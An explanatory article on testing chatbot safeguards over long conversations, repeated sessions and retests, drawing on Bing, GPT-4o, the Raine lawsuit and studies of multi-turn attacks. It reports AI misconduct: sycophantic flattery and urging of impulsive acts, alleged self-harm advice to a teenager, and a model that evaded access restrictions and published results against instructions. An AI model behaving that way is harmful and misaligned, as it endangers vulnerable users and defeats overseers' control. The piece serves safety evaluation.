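# Prolonged testing of consumer chatbot safeguards before release

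## What chatbot safeguards are and how a prolonged test differs from one round of red-teaming

A consumer chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a publicly available product built on a language model, a program that writes replies to what people type. People use chatbots for homework and programming, but also turn to them when they are lonely, ill or sometimes in acute crisis. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures to keep a chatbot from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. They test these safeguards before release, mostly with single prompts or one short period of deliberate attack. Prolonged testing extends this through longer conversations, repeated visits by the same user, more hours of attack, or months of retesting while the developer changes the system.

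### The layers of safeguard

The innermost safeguard is the model's trained behaviour. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI began training its models in early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and answer with supportive language. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate replies, and adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before every conversation.

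Classifiers are separate models that screen the chatbot's inputs or outputs. OpenAI uses them to block replies that break its rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. Anthropic runs one on active Claude.ai conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and shows a banner with helplines when it detects them. A crisis referral can therefore come from the banner or from the model's own reply, and a tester has to record which. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly, so those scores reflect the model more than the product.

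Age settings apply to the account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to the teenage version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists signals used in that estimate, including the general topics of conversation, the time of day, how the person uses the account and how old the account is. When there is little evidence of a user's age, OpenAI defaults to the safer version. Anthropic allows only adults and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

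Some safeguards alert someone close to the user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may be notified if the teenager seems to be in acute distress, though they cannot read the chats. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional equivalent for adults. The user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and the contact then receives a short message without a transcript.

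Account monitoring is the outermost layer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag worrying content or behaviour, and reviewers who then examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Reviewers can ban the user, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

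These layers operate over very different stretches of time. A blocking classifier can act on a single message. The model's replies draw on the whole conversation, and ChatGPT's reminders to take a break appear only in very long sessions. Age estimates and account reviews can draw on weeks of history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs from one chat to later ones, for a limited time and only where a serious concern exists. A test made of single prompts exercises the blocking classifier but not most of the other layers.

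### Misuse and harm to the user

One danger is misuse, in which a user works to get help that the chatbot should withhold. The other is harm to the user, in which a person, often a vulnerable one, comes out of a conversation worse off without anyone attacking the chatbot. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity may reinforce his belief.

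Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a related distinction between requests for harmful output and requests that have a harmless purpose but a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the dose of a drug. This distinction is based on the request, whereas the one between misuse and harm to the user is based on what the person is doing. The categories overlap, since someone in crisis who asks for a method of self-harm and rephrases the request after a refusal is attacking a safeguard while also needing its protection.

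The two dangers call for different tests. Testers looking for misuse check whether any attack can produce a harmful reply. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that do. Testers looking for harm to the user measure how often conversations go wrong when nobody is trying to cause it, so they need believable users more than clever attackers.

Failure also means something different in each kind of test. Withholding dangerous instructions is a success against misuse. But a chatbot that refused every message about suicide would get a perfect score on a refusal test and leave a desperate person without help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Both kinds of test should therefore score over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request.

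### One round of red-teaming, from brief to report

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it as testing a system's safety and security by methodically probing it as an adversary would. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader and covers any organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed the field and found no agreement on precisely what the term means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that without a shared definition of red-teaming, a legal testing requirement is wide open to interpretation, and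 that red-teaming is only one phase of testing.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a round runs. The developer starts from a threat model, a structured account of who might be harmed and by whom, and picks the areas to test and the people to test them, such as scientists, lawyers, doctors and speakers of particular languages. It then chooses which version they will see, either an early one without safeguards to learn what the model can do or a nearly finished one to learn whether the safeguards hold. The testers receive instructions and an interface, and they log each finding with the prompt or conversation, a category, a risk level and the reasons for it. Afterwards the developer decides which findings break its existing policies and whether others call for a new policy. It can also turn the testers'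 prompts into automated tests, and it may publish a summary in the system card, the report on testing that accompanies a model.

Tomas is an invented user who moved to a new city for a job and has just lost it. In a one-off round, a tester whose brief covers self-harm plays him and writes that he has lost his job and cannot see the point of anything. The chatbot replies kindly and names a helpline. She spends the afternoon trying a dozen variations, some blunter and some in the form of a story, and gets a sound answer each time. Her report records no serious failure, which is accurate for those messages and that version of the chatbot.

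### Four ways to prolong a test

Ahmad and colleagues let testers submit whole conversations, so one round of red-teaming need not be limited to single prompts. A test is prolonged if it goes far along at least one of four dimensions.

The most familiar way to prolong a test is to add turns to the conversation, where a turn is one message by either side. Suppose a user, Tomas, talks for two hundred turns about his CV, football and his brother, and his remarks about himself grow darker. Near the end he asks for help with a message telling his brother not to visit. Only the earlier turns make this request worrying. A long conversation can reveal that the model misses the connection, or that it has begun agreeing with everything he says. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards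 should have prevented. A buyer cannot correct for this by lowering every short-test score by the same amount, because single-turn and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. Research by the technology company Cisco, covered in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), found such a difference across 15 commercial models.

Tests of this kind often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play someone like Tomas, because a fixed script cannot react to what the chatbot writes. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends this and fails a whole conversation if any reply in it is inappropriate. The rule is sensible, since one bad reply may be enough to do harm, but it makes conversations of different lengths hard to compare. Suppose each reply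 had a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, and that chance stayed the same throughout the conversation. About 10% of conversations with ten replies would fail, and about 63% of those with a hundred. To show that safety falls with length, testers have to report the safe-response rate, the share of replies judged safe, at each point in the conversation.

Running more sessions on the same account tests what carries over after the user closes a chat. A session is one continuous conversation. Tomas describes his despair on Monday, and on Thursday he opens a new chat and asks only for the message to his brother. Even if the chatbot handles each conversation well by itself, it can fail here because no safety summary exists, the summary has expired, or the model doesn't use it. Repeated sessions also test safeguards that depend on account history. A new test account provides almost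 no data for an age-prediction system, so its results may not apply to an account with months of use, or vice versa. A tester can also check whether the alert to Tomas's trusted contact goes out and how long it takes.

Additional tester-hours matter most when testing for misuse. A tester-hour is one hour of one person's attempts to defeat a safeguard. Testers find some weaknesses only after long trial and error, especially a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats a safeguard across most questions in a prohibited field. Ahmad and colleagues expect that breaking models may take more effort as the models become more robust, so an afternoon of testing that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it once was. The total number of hours can also mislead, because a hundred people with an hour each will try many first ideas, while one person with a hundred hours can study each failure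 and build on it. How many hours are needed to support a given claim is a separate statistical question. Tomas is not attacking anything, so in his case the extra hours are better spent on variety, such as an older Tomas, one who jokes about his despair, or one who writes in Portuguese.

Testing over a longer period, with a retest after each fix, helps account for changes to the product. Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teaming findings from one point in time may no longer describe an updated system. Suppose the developer retrains the model after it missed the danger in Tomas's request. The tester repeats the same conversations and adds one with a user who is merely tired before an exam, to check that the fix hasn't made the chatbot treat every complaint as an emergency. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar routine for its alignment tests, in which the company turns a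 known failure into a fixed test and repeats it across model generations to catch regressions. Retesting also needs new cases alongside the old ones, because fixed tests become less reliable as newer models get better at spotting artificial scenarios. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can make its behaviour in a test look better or worse than its behaviour in use.

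| | One-off red-teaming | Prolonged testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | Prompts or short conversations with one version | Long conversations, or accounts with a history, across versions |
| Attacker's effort | A fixed amount of time, spent once | Repeated attempts that build on earlier ones; for harm to the user, realistic talk without attack |
| What counts as failure | Mainly a harmful reply | Also a missed warning sign, a late lapse, an alert that never goes out, an over-refusal |
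| Repetition | None planned | After each fix or new version, with old and new cases |
| Result reported | Findings with risk levels | Rates by turn and session, tester-hours per successful attack, change since the last version |

The testing described in the right-hand column is hard to do before release. Ahmad and colleagues point out that even a late test version may lack policy enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to abuse, and that a product's safety can be fully assessed only once it is live. A developer that wants to know before launch whether Tomas's contact would hear from anyone has to build test accounts with weeks of history, connect them to the real monitoring tools and put human reviewers on duty. Otherwise, the monitoring and human review get their first real test on the public. A staged release, which opens the system to growing groups of users while the developer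 watches for failures, limits how many people are exposed at once, but even the first group is made up of real users.

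## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: short testing before release and what it missed

In early 2023, Microsoft let early testers use a chatbot built into its Bing search engine before opening it to the general public. Some of them talked to it for hours. NPR described two journalists' experiences in a report that the Boston broadcaster GBH carried. The chatbot called Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press short and ugly, then compared him to Hitler and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to declaring its love.

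Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that turned personal. Microsoft found that problems could begin once a session reached 15 questions, Search Engine Journal reported. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, saying that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. A turn was a question and its reply, so a session could hold ten messages. After that, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so it could not influence new replies.

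According to Microsoft's usage data, only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Mehdi spoke of a million tester previews, and if each had been a single conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long. Testers who sample typical conversations will seldom see such long ones, so they have to look for them deliberately.

Users complained about the cap, and Microsoft soon raised it to six turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By 25 March it was 20 turns per session, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). That exceeded the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble, although the company was also improving the model. Such a cap suits a search tool but would be much harder to defend in a general chatbot, where it could cut off someone in distress mid-conversation.

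### How long OpenAI tested its models

Microsoft's chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI, which was then spending months on safety tests. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about six months of testing, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

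OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the model behind ChatGPT. The release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to catastrophes such as a biological attack. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team, and one of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

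A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. His team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators on standby in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

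The reported week covers the tests for catastrophic misuse. We can't infer from it how long anyone spent checking how GPT-4o would behave after three hours with a lonely user, or whether anyone checked at all. Later accounts often don't distinguish between these two kinds of testing.

By April 2025, testing periods had become even shorter. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, including o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people. One current tester called the practice "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In the replies these outlets relayed, OpenAI did not deny that the periods were shorter. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed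 and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automating tests had saved time.

OpenAI has confirmed only one of the three figures, the week for GPT-4o. "Six months" and "days" are less certain because both come from one newspaper's sources, even though other outlets repeated them. All three figures measure calendar time rather than tester-hours, which a company can raise by adding people. Even so, a week leaves little time to correct a model and test it again.

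The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that the company then trains further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Two weeks later, the company discovered that a few seemingly modest changes could have a large effect when combined.

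### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, or roughly one every ten weeks. They focused on personality and helpfulness, and changed the model's behaviour but not its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals therefore shape how the model behaves.

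The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them. The updated model not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made it worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

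Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations that can block a launch, but at the time these mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company red-teams frontier models and risky new features, so a personality update did not automatically require red-teaming.

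OpenAI has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had listed as something to look for, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had no launch test that measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. They released the model on the strength of the results, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

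OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over months. That passage is preserved in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's community forum.

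OpenAI's changes to its launch process mainly concerned what can stop a release. The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, broaden its offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it would also add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. This phase is the only change that clearly adds time. None of the promises includes a minimum testing period or a minimum conversation length for tests.

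### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

Four months later, in a post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness. It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A spokesperson repeated this to the press the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The company said it was working to make the safeguards hold up in long conversations, and it has since developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*.

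The admission does not include a failure rate. The closest available figures come from the GPT-5 system card, published earlier that August, as the lawyers in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) read it. GPT-4o had a perfect score in a single-prompt test for instructions on self-harm, but it scored 73.5% in a test with several rounds of conversation, failing about one case in four. The lawyers attribute the difference to the more realistic format. Some of it may come from harder questions, because the comparison does not hold the content constant. Even so, the perfect score on the first test was clearly a poor predictor of performance on the second.

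### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine filed that lawsuit in San Francisco on the day of OpenAI's post. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. They are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, and are seeking damages and a court order for stronger protection of minors. The next three paragraphs give their account, which no court has tested.

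Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it he felt numb and anxious, and in December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. Over the following months the chatbot gave him information about methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources, and discouraged him from letting his family see the state he was in. By March he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and its memory had recorded that he was 16.

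The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring detected the crisis. Its automated system scored each message and flagged 377 for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, but the system never stopped a conversation. It gave the last image Adam uploaded a risk score of zero, although months of earlier messages made the image's meaning clear. The family's lawyers say OpenAI was able to analyse patterns across whole conversations, and that doing so would have identified him as a high-risk user.

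The complaint makes broader claims about testing than the press reports it draws on. The lawyers allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google event, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Washington Post had reported a one-week period for the catastrophic-risk tests and complaints from employees, but not that Altman overruled anyone. The lawyers also infer from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

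OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use, Metz reported for Bloomberg.

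Both sides could be right about the messages, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Such a conversation would score highly on a test that only counts referrals. Whether the answers contributed to Adam's death is a separate and harder question.

So far judges have dealt mainly with procedure. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raine case and 11 others be coordinated before a single judge, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until the courts had assigned a trial judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases after the hearing, but the written order lists 12, leaving out one for which the judge had seen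 no proof of proper notice. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more, filed in San Francisco by October. None of these orders decides whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI tested it adequately, but the eight cases that began the coordination all allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. If those cases go ahead, the parties will have to exchange evidence, which may finally establish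 which tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4o and for how long.

### Staged release and who bears the risk

OpenAI defended its general approach before the lawsuits. On the day Adam Raine died, Altman told a conference audience that the company learns to build safe systems through "this iterative process of deploying them to the world" and collecting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. The Raines' lawyers quote this against him, but the argument is a serious one, and recent experience has given OpenAI better evidence for it than it had then.

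*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work on hard problems alone for long periods. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring. The model did things that no earlier evaluation had caught, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". In one case, the model met restrictions on outside access that had made earlier models give up. It spent an hour finding a way around them, then published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. When it replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of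 low severity.

Mehdi defended the Bing preview by saying that a company can find only so much in a laboratory. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, learned which guardrails to strengthen by reviewing six weeks of conversations with its chatbot My AI, according to Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge*. If OpenAI replaces a version of GPT-4o every ten weeks, a six-month test of each version would end after the company had stopped using it. When the new version is safer than the old one, delay also keeps people on the less safe one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, conceded to NPR that a company trying to anticipate every kind of interaction might take so long that a competitor would overtake it.

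Narayanan nevertheless thought Microsoft's release was irresponsible because so many people would be using the product. In a staged release, users bear the risk of problems the developer has not yet found. The first users of OpenAI's long-running model were a small group of employees, and OpenAI monitored the model and could pause it. A teenager using ChatGPT alone at night does not have those protections. Even a release to one per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have reached five million people. OpenAI could restore the earlier model in about a day, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already acted on.

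Developers also learn from real use only what they measure. The A/B test of the April update was a small staged release, and its result was favourable because the people in it liked being agreed with. A user who is growing dependent on a chatbot may well press the thumbs-up button. After the public release, people noticed the flattery within days because it was widespread and easy to recognise. If the Raines' account is right, Adam's decline took months and happened in private, and his parents learned of the conversations only after his death. A trial lasting a week or two would end long before this kind of harm became visible, however many people took part.

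The arguments for and against prolonged testing conflict less than they seem to. In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect the length of real use, which is the central argument for prolonged testing. The rapid replacement of models is a reason not to repeat a six-month programme for every update. It is a much weaker reason not to run a core set of long conversations on every version, alongside slower studies that carry over from one version to the next. Developers can then use staged release to look for failures nobody thought of. Staged release is a poor way to find out whether safeguards hold for 200 messages, because developers can test that with simulated users before anyone is at risk.

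### Which failures a longer test would have caught

Bing's problems were the easiest to catch before release. They began around 15 questions into a conversation, so a few testers told to keep chatting and to talk about themselves would probably have found them in an afternoon. Microsoft needed to test longer conversations, but this would have added hardly any time to its schedule.

More testing time alone would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update, because the company released the model even though testers had already noticed something off. A brief test for sycophancy, with a rule that a bad result blocks the launch, would have done more than another month of the same evaluations. Longer use might have helped catch the cases in which memory made the flattery worse, since these show up only in accounts with some history. A longer A/B test would have been useful only with a different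 measure, such as whether people still thought well of the advice a month after following it.

The compressed week of testing before GPT-4o's launch is harder to judge. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, so a week may well have been too short to rule out serious misuse. But extra weeks of the same tests would have focused on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would have taught OpenAI little about a boy who starts by using the chatbot for geometry homework and ends up confiding in it every night.

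The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is the clearest example of a problem that a prolonged test would have found. OpenAI could have given GPT-4o a multi-turn test before its launch in May 2024, and a result near 73.5% would have been hard to ignore. It is less certain how many turns such a test needs. OpenAI's example involves many messages over a long period, so a conversation of five or six exchanges might miss the effect.

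If the allegations in the Raine case hold up, it involves two failures that call for different tests. The first is what the model wrote after months of conversation, with many personal details stored in its memory. To find this before release, testers would need to use the same accounts day after day, and judges would need to read every reply rather than only count referrals to a helpline. The second is that hundreds of flags allegedly led to no intervention. Testers could have checked this in days, using a test account with a prepared history of worsening messages.

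## An experiment on safety in very long adversarial conversations

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but gave no figure for how much or how soon. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in safeguards against misuse. They had a simulated user pursue a harmful request through 51 chatbot replies and recorded the safe-response rate along the way. Multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns.

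The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. Each conversation had a harmful objective, either to obtain specialised medical advice that should come from a health professional or to obtain dangerous information about building weapons. The researchers published neither the opening requests nor the conversations.

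A second copy of the tested model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the objective. The automated judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

### Short branching conversations and long single ones

Salmani and Lewis number the messages by depth. The opening request has depth 0, the chatbot's replies have odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages have even ones. A conversation that runs to depth 11 therefore contains six chatbot replies, and one that runs to depth 101 contains 51.

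In the short experiment, the conversations branch. The chatbot writes two replies to the opening request, the simulated user writes two follow-ups to each of those, and so on down to depth 11. The number of messages doubles at every step, so a finished tree has 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 replies at the bottom, each ending a different path. The researchers grew ten trees for each combination of model and objective, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices), which keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky exchange. The search covers only the two messages sampled at each step, a tiny part of what the model might have written, although the researchers call it exhaustive.

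A full tree is impossible for long conversations because the number of branches doubles at each level. Each conversation in the second experiment therefore followed a single path to depth 101. There were 50 conversations for each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 for each combination of model and objective.

| Model | Objective | First reply | Depth 11 (6th reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
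| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate starts at 85–100%, falls to 38–61% by the chatbot's sixth reply (depth 11) and reaches 15–44% by its 51st (depth 101). The decline begins around depth 3 or 4, at about the second reply. Rates drop by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, but by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45 replies.

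The starting rates are imprecise because each tree has only two replies at depth 1, so ten trees give 20. All six starting rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 replies, and the paper lists the same rates for the long experiment. If 17 of 20 replies are safe, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%. The 20,480 replies at depth 11 also carry less information than the same number of independent replies would, because half the replies in any tree descend from the same first reply. Even so, the drop is too large and too consistent across six combinations for these weaknesses to explain it.

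### From single replies to whole conversations

For Gemma and the medical objective, 15% of the replies at depth 101 were safe. The experiment continues after an unsafe reply, so a conversation can fail at the third reply, recover, and still count as safe at the 51st. The 15% is therefore not the chance that a whole conversation stays safe.

At most 15% of these conversations can have been safe throughout, because a conversation with no unsafe replies must end with a safe one, and only 15% did. If models never recovered after failing, the share would be exactly 15%. If each reply failed independently, almost no conversation would have 51 safe replies. Salmani and Lewis do not report the actual share, but they recommend that future evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery afterwards.

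Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, report both per-reply and per-conversation failure rates for shorter conversations. They wrote 500 conversations, each with three user messages, in which someone with a serious condition announces a plan to treat it alone and keeps asking about medication. Eight models, most of them commercial, answered all 500. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first reply, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 71.6% of the conversations, which is higher than any of the three per-reply rates. If failures were independent, that figure would have been about 87%. It is lower because failures cluster in the same conversations, partly as a result of some models failing far more often than others.

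About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third. The later safe reply does little for a user who has already read the unsafe advice, and an attacker may need only one complete answer. Developers therefore need to know what share of conversations become unsafe at any point, as well as the share that are unsafe at each reply.

### Whether earlier concessions cause the decline

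Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's own concessions weaken its safeguards. Once a model has partly given in, that reply stays in the conversation and may make the model more likely to give in again.

Their evidence comes from comparing the simulated user's messages with the chatbot's replies. Llama Guard labelled both, and the share of user messages it considered safe generally rose during the long conversations. After depth 30 to 40 that share stayed near or above half, while the chatbot's replies continued to get worse. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

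This is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a message can look harmless in isolation and still pursue the harmful goal. A user who has half an answer can ask for the rest without naming the subject. The classifier judging the replies may also become stricter about borderline ones near the end of a long hostile conversation, which would produce a falling rate even if the replies stayed the same. The paper mentions a comparison between scoring with the full conversation and scoring each turn separately, but does not give the result. No person checked Llama Guard's labels.

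Using the same model as attacker and target adds more uncertainty. A model with safety training may attack less forcefully than a determined human, who would then do more damage. Or it may write messages that a copy of itself is unusually likely to go along with. Each model also faces a different opponent, so the table can't be used to rank the three. Salmani and Lewis don't try to rank them, and they describe the work as a proof of concept that does not isolate any cause.

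One way to test the explanation is to control the earlier replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *DelusionEval*, using real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their chatbot use. They show a model part of a log and ask it for the next reply, which they grade but never feed back into the conversation. Any earlier concessions to the user therefore come from another chatbot, mostly GPT-4o. Models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

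They then separated the effect of the conversation's length from that of how often the earlier chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, by about four percentage points, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Length therefore seems to have an effect of its own. They detected no effect on replies that actively facilitated harm, which are closest to what Salmani and Lewis measured. The judge that graded the replies matched human labels only 78% of the time.

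*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations in which the user is distressed with matched ones in which the user is also delusional. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer safety interventions when the user was delusional (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more when the user was only distressed (+0.26). Accepting what someone says about a bad week is ordinary sympathy and need not lead to harm. Earlier concessions probably contribute to the decline in some conversations, but none of these studies shows that they are its main cause.

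### Cisco's test of 15 commercial models

Cisco found that single-turn and multi-turn tests rank commercial models differently (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). The company sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The rates below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

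| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
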